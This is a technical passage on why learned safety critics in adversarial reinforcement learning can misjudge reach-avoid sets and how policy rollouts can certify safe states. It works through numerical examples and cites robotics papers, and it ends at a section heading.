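Li and colleagues train their networks with a max-min version of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. OpenAI's tutorial *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains that standard DDPG replaces the maximum in the training target with the action of a slowly updated copy of the actor. That action only approximately maximises the critic. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a method for training robot controllers against an adversary, does this for both players. Its safety critic's target contains the critic's own value at the next state, for a control drawn from the current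 actor and a disturbance drawn from the current adversary.

A loss of this kind measures how far the critic is from satisfying the equation for the actor and adversary it is trained with. The replay buffer may contain exploratory actions that neither network would choose, but the target always uses the actor's and adversary's own actions from the next step on. If the loss is zero at every state, the critic is consistent with that actor and adversary, but both of them may be poor.

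### Exact critics with the wrong boundary

In the running example, let the actor always choose the same control u and the adversary the same disturbance d. The state stands still where x = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), which is at x = −(u + d). Below that point it slides down to the target, and above it climbs away. Four pairs give four different boundaries:

| Actor | Adversary in training | Learned safe set | States from which this actor succeeds against every allowed disturbance |
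|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | d = 0.5 | (−2, 0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| u = 0 | d = 0.5 | (−2, −0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |
| u = −1 | d = 0 | (−2, 1.0) | (−2, 0.5) |
| u = 0 | d = 0 | (−2, 0) | (−2, −0.5) |

In each row the critic is the exact value function of its pair, so the critic loss is zero on any data. More samples or a larger network would not improve the critic.

The weak controller in the second row never pushes. The states from −0.5 up to 0.5 are false-unsafe, and they make up two fifths of the true reach-avoid set. At x = −0.5 the critic's value is zero, although the best controller achieves a discounted value of almost 0.25 there (with γ = 0.99), about half the largest value of any state.

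The third row pairs the best controller with a weak adversary that never applies a disturbance. From x = 0.6, the state falls below −1 after 162 steps, and the critic gives 0.6 a value of about 0.08, which is correct when there is no disturbance. If the disturbance is 0.5 instead, the system never reaches the target. All states from 0.5 up to 1.0 are false-safe. This critic makes the same mistake as the false critics in the previous section, but without a small Bellman error or a gap in the data.

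When both players are weak, as in the last row, the two errors partly offset each other. Every state in (−2, 0) belongs to the true reach-avoid set, so the learned set contains no false-safe states. A safety filter that uses this actor as its fallback can still fail to keep the system safe. At x = −0.3 the critic's value is positive and some controller could save the system, but this actor cannot, because with u = 0 and d = 0.5 the next state is −0.298 and the state keeps rising.

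### A poor actor shrinks the set, a poor adversary inflates it

A state belongs to the reach-avoid set if there is one control policy that succeeds from it against every disturbance policy. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, call the order of these two conditions crucial. A suboptimal actor can be that policy. If the problem has no disturbance, or if the adversary is the worst possible one for this particular actor, then a positive value from an exact critic means that the actor succeeds from that state. The state is therefore in the reach-avoid set, and the actor's suboptimality only makes the learned set smaller.

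Rao and colleagues state this inclusion for every pair of a control policy and a disturbance policy, which is too general. In the running example without a target and with the single constraint x < 2, the pair u = −1 and d = 0 keeps every state up to 1.0 safe, but the disturbance d = 0.5 drives every state above 0.5 over the limit, whatever the controller does. The inclusion holds when the disturbance policy is a worst response to the control policy.

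A false-safe state must therefore have a cause other than a poor actor, such as value error, a weak adversary, or an equation whose exact solution is not the safety value function.

The requirement on the adversary is hard to meet because a worst response is specific to one controller, so every update of the actor can make the adversary out of date. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how much a controller's apparent quality depends on the adversary it faces. In their pendulum game, the controller has to swing a rod upright and keep it within 10 degrees of the vertical while the adversary applies an opposing torque. They trained controllers and adversaries with three methods, then tested every controller against every adversary.

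The baseline trained all networks with SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, at the same learning rate. Its controller won 80 per cent of games against the disturbance it had trained with, but only 61 per cent against the MAGICS disturbance and 60 per cent against the third method's. An exact critic of the original pair would have matched the first figure but greatly overestimated the other two.

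The effect doesn't always appear. With A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, the baseline controller won 53 per cent of its games against its own disturbance and 60 per cent against the MAGICS disturbance, so its own disturbance was the harder opponent.

### What an exact maximum would change

The critic loss in Li and colleagues' paper contains the exact maximum over controls and minimum over disturbances. If that loss were zero at every state, their uniqueness theorem would imply that the critic is the true value function, regardless of the actor. Yet they warn about suboptimal solutions just below the formula.

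The two statements are compatible if their program computes the target as DDPG usually does. In that case, the loss that falls to zero during training is the loss for the policy pair, and the theorem about the optimality equation does not apply to it.

A near-zero loss is also compatible with a wrong boundary when the program computes the maximum and minimum exactly, because the loss can be small without being zero. The exact critic of the weak controller (u = 0, d = 0.5) is an example. Changing the control or the disturbance by at most 1 moves the next state by at most 0.01. This critic's values at two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, because the margins r and c have slope 1 and one step with discounting multiplies distances by 0.99 × 1.01, which is just below 1. (Li and colleagues use the same condition to prove that their value function is continuous.)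 The critic's error in the optimality equation is therefore below 0.01 at every state, and its loss with the exact maximum and minimum is below 0.0001, even though its boundary is wrong by 1.0.

The critic of the weak adversary satisfies the optimality equation almost as closely, with an error of about 0.002 at x = 0.6. A single step against the stronger disturbance does little harm, and the system fails only because that harm repeats at every step.

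Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, tested whether the error in the optimality equation is a good guide to a policy's quality. They used ordinary sums of rewards and problems small enough for exact computation. For each policy they took its true value function, so there was no value error, and measured the optimality error as how much a single best action at each state would improve that value. They then compared training the policy to minimize this error with training it to maximize average value.

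They also proved a bound:

average value shortfall ≤ K/(1 − γ) × average optimality error

The shortfall is the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value, averaged over the starting states of interest. The factor K is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state, with later visits discounted, to how often that state appears in the training sample. If the two frequencies match for every state, K is 1. If the sample leaves out a state that the optimal policy visits, K is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For γ = 0.99 and K = 25, the multiplier is 2,500.

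The experiments used randomly generated problems with 30 states and four actions. When the sample matched the optimal policy's visits, the two methods performed equally well. Geist and colleagues then increased K from 1 to 25 in 100 such problems, using a single starting state. Maximising the value worked equally well for every K. Minimising the optimality error worked much less well as K grew, until the policy was no better than the initial one. Yet this method always reached a lower optimality error than the other. In another experiment, the optimality error sometimes rose for the policies that improved most.

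The problems had no adversary or safety constraint, and the gradients were exact, which is more favourable than any real training run. The dependence on K probably matters more for safety than it did in those problems, because the important states lie along the best escape manoeuvre, and an actor that has never found that manoeuvre collects little data along it. Li and colleagues instead sample states from a broad distribution, which avoids an infinite K, but in twelve dimensions a narrow manoeuvre still gets a very small share of the samples.

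### Why training settles on a poor pair

An actor network improves by changing its control in the direction that raises the critic's value, but the critic of a poor actor can be flat exactly where improvement is most necessary. For the weak controller with the disturbance at 0.5, pushing with u = −1 for one step helps only if it brings the next state below −0.5, which requires x < −0.4901. At x = −0.4 the critic gives zero for every control, because its value is calculated with the actor returning to u = 0 one step later. The actor needs a long series of pushes to save that state, but no single push raises the critic's value.

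Suppose each round of training changes the control only at states where the critic shows a gain, and the critic then becomes exact again. In each round the boundary moves up by 1 per cent of the remaining distance to its correct position, 0.5. Starting from −0.5, it takes 463 rounds to come within 0.01 of that position, even though the critic loss is zero at the end of every round.

A neural network would probably be faster here. Below −0.5 the slope clearly favours pushing down, and the network would tend to generalize this to higher states, where pushing down also happens to be correct. Such generalization doesn't help when the correct action changes between states. For example, a car too close to a barrier to brake has to swerve, so what it learned about braking from further away is misleading.

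The actor can also get stuck at a local maximum. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but the gap on the left leads to a dead end. If the actor has learned to steer left, steering slightly less to the left brings the car closer to the obstacle and lowers the value. The gradient therefore pushes the actor back to the left, and it never switches to the better side. Random exploration can find the route on the right only if it deviates far enough from the actor's usual steering for long enough.

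Wang, Hu and colleagues observed something similar with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. An adversary applied torques to the robot's paws and tipped it over. Under the baseline controller, the robot could not get up again and moved along on its face and back. Under the MAGICS controller, it turned the fall into a roll and kept running. The average reward against this disturbance was 972 with MAGICS and 361 with the baseline. The reward curves of both methods had levelled off, so the baseline had converged, but to a much worse solution. These experiments used ordinary rewards rather than a safety value function, but the baseline failed to recover from a dangerous state, which is what a safety controller is meant to do.

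Training two opponents adds a further difficulty, since each of them changes the problem that the other has to solve. A simple game shows the effect. Let the controller choose u to make the product u × d large, while the adversary chooses d to make it small. The equilibrium is u = d = 0. If both follow their slopes at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

u ← u + 0.1d and d ← d − 0.1u

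and u² + d² grows by 1 per cent per round. The pair spirals outwards from the equilibrium until it meets the limits on u and d. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that naive training against an adversary can oscillate severely and fail to converge.

A low critic loss doesn't rule out such a cycle. If the critic learns faster than the two players' policies change, it can accurately estimate the value of each pair of policies along the way. The learned safe set then depends on when training stops, and at some points in the cycle the adversary is weak against the current controller.

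### Adversary pools

Keeping old opponents is one remedy for cycling. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac train a safety controller and a failure-seeking disturbance together through many simulated games. According to their poster on *ISAACS*, the method keeps a leaderboard of policies and updates it by playing them against each other. A controller that can only beat the latest disturbance drops in rank when it plays an earlier one.

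A pool of adversaries reduces overoptimism but may not eliminate it. For a fixed controller, the worst result over the pool cannot be lower than the worst result over all allowed disturbances, because the pool is a subset of them. Suppose the pool in the running example contains the constant disturbances −0.5, 0 and 0.3. The controller u = −1 withstands all three from every state in (−2, 0.7), so the states from 0.5 up to 0.7 remain false-safe. Adding d = 0.5 to the pool would remove the error, but in a system with twelve state variables, nobody knows in advance which disturbance is missing.

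After training, engineers can test the original adversary by freezing the controller and training a new adversary against it. If the new adversary wins from states with positive values, the original was too weak. If it doesn't win, it may also have got stuck in a suboptimal policy.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tried their method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the optimal solution numerically for comparison. When they relied on the learned model directly, it mostly performed well but still had some safety violations. They recommend checking the learned policy during operation instead of trusting its values.

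### Different learning speeds and what the proofs assume

Another remedy is to make the adversary learn faster than the controller, so that it stays close to a worst-case response. MAGICS does this by multiplying the adversary's learning rate by a constant. It also changes the critic's update to account for how a change in the critic affects the actor and the adversary. With A2C, this makes each critic update take about 5.5 times as much computation. With SAC, the full calculation takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary update, and an approximation reduces this to 1.8 times.

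Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that training then converges to an equilibrium if the networks and losses are smooth, the sampling noise averages to zero, and the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds, with the critic's shrinking faster than the players'. The adversary's learning rate must also exceed the controller's by a large enough factor. Above all, training must start close enough to that equilibrium.

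The equilibrium in the theorem is local. No small change to the controller's network improves its result once the adversary has adapted, and no small change to the adversary's network lowers the value. The actor that keeps steering left into a dead end can satisfy this condition. The paper also shows that other points where all gradients are zero are unstable if the adversary learns fast enough, so a small perturbation lets training escape from them. This result provides no escape from a poor local equilibrium, which attracts nearby training runs just as a good one does. The paper cites a proof of global convergence for when the controller's objective has a particularly simple shape, such as strong concavity, but there is no general reason to expect such a shape with deep networks.

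This equilibrium also need not satisfy the optimality equation, which requires the best choice at each state separately. Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that an equilibrium between whole policies generally differs from a state-by-state equilibrium, although the two coincide in special cases.

A faster adversary alone did not always improve the controller. The third method in the pendulum tournament used a faster adversary without the special critic update. With A2C, its controller won between 36 and 41 per cent of its games, fewer than the ordinary baseline against each of the three disturbances. With SAC on HalfCheetah, however, the faster adversary led to higher rewards than the baseline. The complete method did better than both in most comparisons. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested the complete method on a four-legged robot with 36 state variables while a person tugged at it. The robot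 withstood pulls from different directions with this method but fell to weaker pulls with the baseline, although both controllers had trained with simulated forces of up to 50 newtons.

Rao and colleagues (2026) separate learning speeds differently. They want a single policy that performs a task and stays safe at all times, and they use two critics. One estimates how safe the current policy is, so by design it solves the equation of a given policy pair. The other combines this safety value with the task reward, and its values determine the policy. The safety critic learns on the faster timescale, so that its estimate nearly matches the current policy's safety value before the policy changes much. The separation matters because a tiny change in the second critic can switch the best action at a state to a very different one, and the policy's safety value then jumps.

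Their convergence proof assumes finitely many states, controls and disturbances, with a table entry for every combination. The main analysis also assumes that every entry is updated in each round. The proof requires training targets that are correct on average and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates. The slower critic's step size must become negligible relative to the faster critic's. Under these conditions, the values converge to a set of optimal solutions of the combined problem.

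The table also avoids the problem described at the start of this section, because at each state the policy compares all the entries and takes the best control and the worst disturbance for the current values. There is no actor network that could stop at a local maximum or adversary network that could lag behind. Rao and colleagues use neural networks in their experiments on continuous control tasks with adversarial disturbances, where they report stable training and near-zero safety violations. The convergence theorem does not cover those networks, and a low violation rate is little evidence of safety if the adversary is weak.

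## When an exact solution still gives the wrong set

The critic can have the wrong sign even when training has none of the flaws described so far, meaning that the actor and adversary are optimal, the data cover every state, and the critic satisfies its Bellman equation exactly. The equation may have solutions other than the true value function, and a discount factor may change the equation so that its solution has a different boundary.

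### Success that never arrives

Without a discount factor, the reach-avoid equation is

V(x) = max_u min_d min{ c(x), max{ r(x), V(f(x, u, d)) } }

In the running example, the correct value function is about 0.5 for every state between −1.5 and 0.5, because the controller can bring the system from any of these states to the middle of the target, near −1.5, where both margins are about 0.5. From 0.5 upward, the disturbance can stop the system from ever getting closer to the target than it was at the start, so the value is −(x + 1). At the boundary x = 0.5, the value drops from about 0.5 to −1.5.

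If the values from 0.5 upward are replaced with 0.1 and the rest are unchanged, the altered function solves the undiscounted equation exactly. But this function is positive at states from which the system never reaches the target. At x = 0.6, for example, the best control against the worst disturbance leads to 0.601, where the value is also 0.1. The target margin is negative there and the constraint margin is above 2.5, so neither changes the result, and both sides of the equation equal 0.1. The same holds at every other state from 0.5 upward. With γ = 0.99, the same false values left a Bellman error of 0.001.

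The equation can have a false solution because it only relates each state's value to the next state's value. A positive value at 0.6, which indicates success, can depend on a positive value at 0.601, which depends on the value at the state after that, and so on, even if the system never reaches the target. Li and colleagues plot a false solution for this same system and point out that the states where such a solution is positive need not form the reach-avoid set.

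An algorithm that applies the equation repeatedly can end at either solution, depending on its first guess. If the first guess is the smaller of the two margins at the current state, the value after k rounds describes the best result within k steps. The value at state 0.49 turns positive after 504 rounds, and the values at states from 0.5 upward never do. If the first guess is 0.1 everywhere, the values at states from 0.5 upward stay at 0.1. A neural network starts from random weights, so its first guess is not known to be safe unless someone chooses it deliberately. Hsu and colleagues did so in three of their tasks by first fitting the network to one or both of the current margins.

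### Safety without a target

If the task is only to avoid failure, circular reasoning has the opposite effect. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study a critic b(s, a) that is 0 if action a in state s is safe and 1 if it leads to unavoidable failure. Their systems have no disturbance and finitely many actions. With i(s) equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the equation is

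b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min_a′ b(s′, a′)

Under the equation, an action is unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The equation has no discount factor and can have infinitely many solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that one of them labels everything unsafe. In every other solution, the states with at least one safe action form a set that the system can stay in forever without failing and cannot enter from outside.

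The first property follows from the equation. If a state has an action labeled 0, that state is not a failure, and taking the action leads to a state that also has an action labeled 0. A controller that always picks such an action never fails. Checking one step at a time is enough here because avoiding failure forever only requires being safe now and moving to another safe state. Reaching a target also requires arriving there after finitely many steps.

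An exact binary critic of this kind therefore has no false-safe states, but it can have many false-unsafe ones. For example, a robot might operate in a building with two rooms, no door between them, and an open stairwell in each. A critic that labels the whole second room unsafe solves the equation, because every move there leads to another state with the same label. Castellano and colleagues call their safe sets maximal, but only in the sense that a solution cannot leave out states from which the system could enter the rest of the set. A solution can still leave out the entire second room, because the robot cannot get from there to the first.

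Their learning algorithm adds states known in advance to be safe, which in their experience helps prevent the network from labelling everything unsafe. It then retrains the network until its labels agree with the equation on all recorded transitions. In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum, the algorithm did better than the discounted safety critic of Fisac and colleagues. Missing data is still a problem, because the labels are checked only on recorded transitions.

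### A distant failure fades from view

Most researchers use a discount factor to get a unique solution. Fisac and colleagues introduced the usual equation for safety without a target, which in the sign convention used here is

V(x) = (1 − γ) c(x) + γ min{ c(x), max_u V(x′) }

The discounted equation has exactly one bounded solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot safety, still presents this equation as the learnable substitute for the undiscounted one. The discounted solution matches the undiscounted value only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At any fixed γ below 1, it can be positive at a state from which failure is certain.

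Take a system whose constraint margin is 1 for k steps and then −1 forever, whatever the controller does. A car sliding on ice towards a ditch is roughly in this position. Let V_k be the value k steps before the failure. After the failure the value is −1, since (1 − γ)(−1) + γ(−1) = −1. Before it, the next state's value is always below the current margin of 1, so

V_k = (1 − γ) + γV_{k−1}

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − V_k = γ(1 − V_{k−1}). The gap to 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by the factor γ with every step away from the failure. Therefore

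V_k = 1 − 2γ^k

The exact critic's value k steps before the car is in the ditch is positive as soon as γ^k is less than one half. For γ = 0.99 that happens at k = 69, and for γ = 0.95 at k = 14. At 20 actions a second, 69 steps take about three and a half seconds, so with γ = 0.99 the exact critic gives a positive value to a car that will certainly be in the ditch by then. The Bellman error is zero at every step, so better training only brings the network closer to this wrong value.

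With a shallower failure, the value is positive even closer to the failure. If the margin falls to −0.1 instead of −1, the value is 1 − 1.1γ^k, which for γ = 0.99 is positive ten or more steps before the failure. The sign therefore depends on how deep the violation is and how large the margin was before it, although neither affects whether the system fails.

The same thing happens in the running example if we remove the target and impose the single constraint x < 2. The system can stay below 2 forever only from states up to 0.5. Let the margin be c(x) = max(2 − x, −10), where −10 is the lower limit Li and colleagues put on their margins. For γ = 0.95, the exact solution is positive up to about x = 1.71, but from x = 1.7 the system breaks the constraint after 23 steps, even with the best control.

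### A distant success fades too

Hsu and colleagues extended the discounted equation to problems with a target. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, write it with positive values for success:

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ r(x), c(x) } + γ min{ c(x), max{ r(x), max_u V(x′) } }

Hsu and colleagues proved that the positive set of this equation's exact solution always lies inside the true reach-avoid set, so any error is conservative. The positive set grows as γ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

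Both errors have the same cause. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it ends at once, and the current margins decide the result. An early end therefore counts in favour of a doomed car, because it has not crashed yet, and against a drone on its way to the gate, because it has not arrived yet.

The table below shows how the upper boundary of the exact solution moves in the running example. The second column covers the task of keeping x below 2, and the third covers the original reach-avoid task. The correct boundary is 0.5 for both tasks.

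| γ | Safety only, earlier equation | Reach-avoid, earlier equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.71 | −0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | −0.27 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With γ = 0.95, the reach-avoid equation leaves out half of the true set, which runs from −2 to 0.5. The safety equation wrongly includes an interval of unsafe states 1.2 wide.

Some discounted formulations can err in either direction. Solanki and colleagues note that the safe set in Akametalu and colleagues' version can be too large or too small at a given discount factor, because late failures carry less weight. They also object that Fisac and colleagues inserted the discount into the equation without deriving it from any score for a whole trajectory. Castellano and colleagues object that even a small error can destroy what makes a safe set useful, the ability to stay inside it, because the wrong set may contain states from which every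 action leads out.

### Raising γ during training

The usual remedy is to start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. Hsu and colleagues start at γ = 0.8 in several tasks and halve the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training run, up to a maximum of 0.999999. The low initial value lets the network quickly learn what happens within a few steps, and each increase extends the horizon. When Hsu and colleagues started with a high value such as 0.99, training converged extremely slowly and the network did not learn the value function well.

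The schedule reduces the discounting error, but it also weakens the contraction that makes the solution unique. At γ = 0.999999, applying the equation once shrinks the largest error by only a millionth, and the false solutions from the start of this section satisfy the equation almost exactly. In the running example, a false value of 0.1 at every lost state leaves a Bellman error of only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 0.6.

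The proof that the reach-avoid set errs on the small side also applies only to exact solutions. Hsu and colleagues compared the sign of the learned value with the outcome of running the learned policy. For a simulated car with three state variables, the rate of false successes, where the value predicted success but the policy failed, was 6.6 per cent with a high turning rate and 7.9 per cent with a low one. It was 20 per cent for a lunar lander and 23.3 per cent for a pursuit game between two cars. Some of these states may belong to the true set, since a better policy might succeed from them. Even so, the equation's bias toward a smaller set did not carry over to the networks.

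### A discount that preserves the sign

Li and colleagues put the discount in a different place. They multiply each margin along a trajectory by a power of γ and never average it with the current margin. For a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the score for reaching the target at step t is

g_γ(t) = min{ γ^t r(x_t), c(x₀), γc(x₁), …, γ^t c(x_t) }

The value V_γ(x) is the largest score over all t that the best control policy can achieve from x against the worst disturbance policy. Multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so the score at step t is positive exactly when the system is in the target at step t and has kept the constraint until then. V_γ is therefore positive exactly on the reach-avoid set, for every γ between 0 and 1.

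If the doomed car's target margin is −1 throughout and its constraint margin falls from 1 to −1 after k steps, its value under this definition is −γ^k. With γ = 0.99 and k = 69, that is about −0.5, whereas the earlier safety equation gives +0.0003.

This value function satisfies Li and colleagues' Bellman equation, which is the undiscounted reach-avoid equation above with γV(f(x, u, d)) in place of V(f(x, u, d)).

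The contraction proof compares two bounded functions that differ by at most 1 at every state. After multiplication by γ, their values at the next state differ by at most γ. Taking the larger of each value and r(x), or the smaller of each value and c(x), cannot widen this gap, and neither can the maximum over controls or the minimum over disturbances. Applying the equation once therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, so V_γ is the only bounded function that satisfies it. The constant 0.1 is no longer a false solution, because the equation turns it into 0.099.

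Li and colleagues conclude that γ need not be raised during training. They argue that earlier methods solve N equations in turn, raising γ each time, so their own method should in theory take 1/N of the time. The saving is probably smaller in practice, since Hsu and colleagues change γ within a single training run without waiting for convergence at each value.

Their second theorem concerns smoothness. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. Let L_f be such a constant for the system's rule f, so that one step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most L_f when both get the same control and disturbance. After t steps, two trajectories that began a distance δ apart are at most L_f^t δ apart. The discount multiplies any resulting difference in the margins by γ^t. If

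γL_f < 1

the product (γL_f)^t never exceeds 1, so V_γ changes no faster than the steeper of the two margin functions.

In the running example, L_f is 1.01, and the condition holds for γ below about 0.9901. The undiscounted value drops by 2 at x = 0.5, while V_γ with γ = 0.99 falls to zero with a slope of less than 1. With γ = 0.999, the condition fails, and V_γ falls from about 0.18 at x = 0.4999 to zero at x = 0.5. For a neural network, fitting this drop is hardly different from fitting a jump.

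In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in continuous time, starting from a discounted value function by Choi and colleagues. They multiply the margin at time s by e^(−λs), where λ is the discount rate, and prove that the resulting operator is a contraction. Their condition for a bounded slope over an infinite horizon is that λ is at least the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. This matches the condition on γ, since in both cases the discount has to offset the spreading of nearby trajectories. They write that earlier work had achieved either contraction or the correct sign, but not both, although Li and colleagues' discrete-time operator already had both.

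### Where the true value is almost zero

The correct sign comes with a drawback, because discounting a distant success shrinks the only signal that separates it from no success. Like V_γ in the running example's lost states, the value functions of El-Hajj and colleagues and Solanki and colleagues are exactly zero at states that never reach the target. Their reachable sets therefore require a strict inequality, which a trained network cannot preserve when its outputs are slightly off.

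On the other side of the boundary, the values can be tiny. From x = 0.4, which is well inside the reach-avoid set, the system needs about 300 steps to get deep into the target. For γ = 0.95 the best score comes at step 294, when the target margin is about 0.36:

0.95²⁹⁴ × 0.36 ≈ 0.0000001

For γ = 0.99 the best score comes at step 301, with a margin of about 0.5:

0.99³⁰¹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.024

The first number is about as small as the rounding steps near 1 in single-precision arithmetic, which is commonly used for neural networks. A network with an error of one millionth could output either a positive or a negative value at x = 0.4. With γ = 0.99, the error would have to exceed 0.024 to make that value negative.

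In general, suppose that the critic's value error is at most ε at every state. The critic is then certainly positive where the true value is above ε and certainly negative where it is below −ε. Everywhere in between, the bound on the error leaves the sign open. As a chain of sets,

{x : V(x) > ε} ⊆ learned safe set ⊆ {x : V(x) > −ε}

How much ε matters in practice depends on how many states have a value within ε of zero. The table shows the share of the running example's reach-avoid set where V_γ is at most ε.

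| Value error ε | Undecided share, γ = 0.95 | Undecided share, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 15% | 0.02% |

With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 leaves more than a third of the set undecided, even though it is only 2 per cent of the largest value of any state. Greater accuracy does not help much at this γ, because V_γ near the boundary is proportional to the distance from 0.5 raised to the power ln(1/γ)/ln(1.01). This exponent is about 5.2 for γ = 0.95, so a critic that is ten times as accurate narrows the undecided stretch by a factor of only 1.6. For γ = 0.99 the exponent is close to 1, and the stretch narrows almost in proportion to the error.

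The table counts only states that the critic might wrongly leave out. Marking unsafe states as safe is the worse error, and no choice of γ reduces it, because a critic that is too high by 0.5 or more marks all those states as safe. Shrinking the learned set by a margin of ε guards against this, but it also excludes at least some of the states counted in the table.

A larger γ also allows a larger value error for the same Bellman error, because the bound on the value error is the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. If the Bellman error is at most 0.0001 everywhere, the value error can be as large as 0.002 for γ = 0.95, 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.1 for γ = 0.999. The undecided stretch just below 0.5 still shrinks as γ increases, from a width of about 0.68 to 0.04 to less than a millionth. This comparison assumes that training achieves the same Bellman error in all three cases, which is least likely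 when the value function is nearly a jump.

### What Li and colleagues found when they varied γ

Li and colleagues trained their networks with several discount factors and estimated the volume of the learned set from 10,000 random states. They report that a small γ can make the learned set too small, which they attribute to numerical errors at states that reach the target late. A large γ can destabilise learning and lead to suboptimal solutions. In their highway task, the set learned with the earlier reach-avoid equation at γ = 0.95 was also too small, as the theory predicts for that equation at a fixed γ.

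The learned policy took longer on average to reach the target as the discount factor γ increased, because a smaller γ rewards early arrival more strongly. Strong discounting can be useful in a race, but it can also make the policy prefer a quick arrival with little clearance to a slower one with more.

The critic loss also fell quickly when γ satisfied the smoothness condition. This is evidence that training is easier, but not that the boundary is right. In the running example, γ = 0.95 satisfies the condition by a wide margin, yet an error of 0.01 still leaves 38 per cent of the set undecided.

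They settled on γ = 0.95 for both the drone race and the highway, which they found smooth enough to learn and not unnecessarily conservative. Their later checks follow trajectories for 15 steps in the drone race and 30 on the highway, so a success at the end keeps about 46% (0.95¹⁵) or 21% (0.95³⁰) of its value. In the running example, a success after 294 steps keeps less than a millionth of its value.

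A discount factor that suits one system can therefore be useless for another, or for the same system with a finer time step. If engineers halve the time step, every manoeuvre takes twice as many steps, and a γ of 0.95 has to rise to about 0.975 to give a distant success the same weight. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that convergence then takes more rounds, because each application of the equation removes less of the remaining error.

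## Certifying states by following the learned policy

After training, Li and colleagues simulate the learned actor from a chosen starting state instead of relying on the sign of the critic. They try to prove that every disturbed trajectory from a small ball of states around that start reaches the target without breaking the constraint. They add the whole ball to a *certified set* only if the proof succeeds, so the set may leave out some safe states.

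To certify a state, the proof needs only one sequence of controls that works against every disturbance within the limits. The actor only suggests this sequence. A poor actor's suggestions fail more often, which makes the certified set smaller, but every state in that set still belongs to the true reach-avoid set. The proof doesn't use the adversary network, because it must already cover every disturbance within the limits.

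### The Lipschitz test

Li and colleagues start at the centre of the ball, x̄₀, and run the actor for T steps with the disturbance set to zero. This gives a nominal trajectory x̄₀, x̄₁, …, x̄_T and a sequence of controls ū₀, ū₁, …, ū_{T−1}. The proof then assumes that the real system applies this same sequence of controls, whatever the disturbance.

The next step bounds how far a disturbed trajectory can stray from the nominal one. Let L_x be the Lipschitz constant of the rule f with respect to the state (L_f in the previous section), L_d the corresponding constant for the disturbance, ε_d the largest size of the disturbance, and ε the radius of the ball. The deviation is then at most

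Δ₀ = ε, Δ_{t+1} = L_x Δ_t + L_d ε_d

Every state that the system can be in at step t lies within Δ_t of x̄_t. If the target function r and the constraint function c have Lipschitz constants L_r and L_c, their values at all these states are at least

ř_t = r(x̄_t) − L_r Δ_t and č_t = c(x̄_t) − L_c Δ_t

The ball passes if, at some step t up to the horizon T, the target bound ř_t is positive and the constraint bounds č₀, č₁, …, č_t are all positive. In that case, every trajectory that starts in the ball satisfies the constraint through step t and is in the target at step t.

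Li and colleagues also multiply these bounds by powers of γ, which makes the result a lower bound on their discounted value function. The powers do not change the sign of the bounds, so a late success certifies a state just as an early one does.

This calculation uses only the actor's outputs along one trajectory. It doesn't require knowing how much the network's output changes with small changes in its input, so the network's size and architecture hardly matter.

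### Following the policy from x = −0.8

In the running example, L_x is 1.01, L_d is 0.01 and ε_d is 0.5, and both margin functions have slope 1. Take the ball of radius 0.1 around −0.8, which contains the states from −0.9 to −0.7, and let the actor always choose u = −1. The formulas become

x̄_t = 1 − 1.8 × 1.01^t and Δ_t = 0.6 × 1.01^t − 0.5

| Step t | Nominal state | Deviation Δ_t | Nominal target margin | Target bound ř_t | Constraint bound č_t |
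|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.800 | 0.100 | −0.200 | −0.300 | 1.100 |
| 15 | −1.090 | 0.197 | 0.090 | −0.107 | 0.714 |
| 23 | −1.263 | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.483 |
| 30 | −1.426 | 0.309 | 0.426 | 0.117 | 0.265 |
| 38 | −1.627 | 0.376 | 0.627 | 0.251 | −0.003 |

With a horizon of 15, the test fails because some disturbed states may not be in the target, even though the nominal state already is. With a horizon of 30, it succeeds because every possible state at step 30 lies between about −1.73 and −1.12. The earliest step that works is 23. From step 38 on, the deviation is so large that some trajectories may have fallen below −2, so none of those steps works. The test still succeeds with a longer horizon because it accepts any step up to T.

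Repeating the test with balls of radius 0.1 everywhere gives the certified sets below. The true set is (−2, 0.5).

| Actor | Horizon | Certified set | Share of the true set |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 15 | (−2, −0.79) | 48% |
| u = −1 | 30 | (−2, −0.61) | 55% |
| u = −1 | 51 or more | (−2, −0.40) | 64% |
| u = 0 | 51 or more | (−2, −0.80) | 48% |

The weak actor u = 0 certifies fewer states than the best actor at the same horizon, but it certifies none falsely. An overoptimistic critic does not affect any of these rows. At x = 0.6, the critic trained against a weak adversary was positive, but the target bound for u = −1 is negative at every step.

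### Why x = 0.3 is never certified

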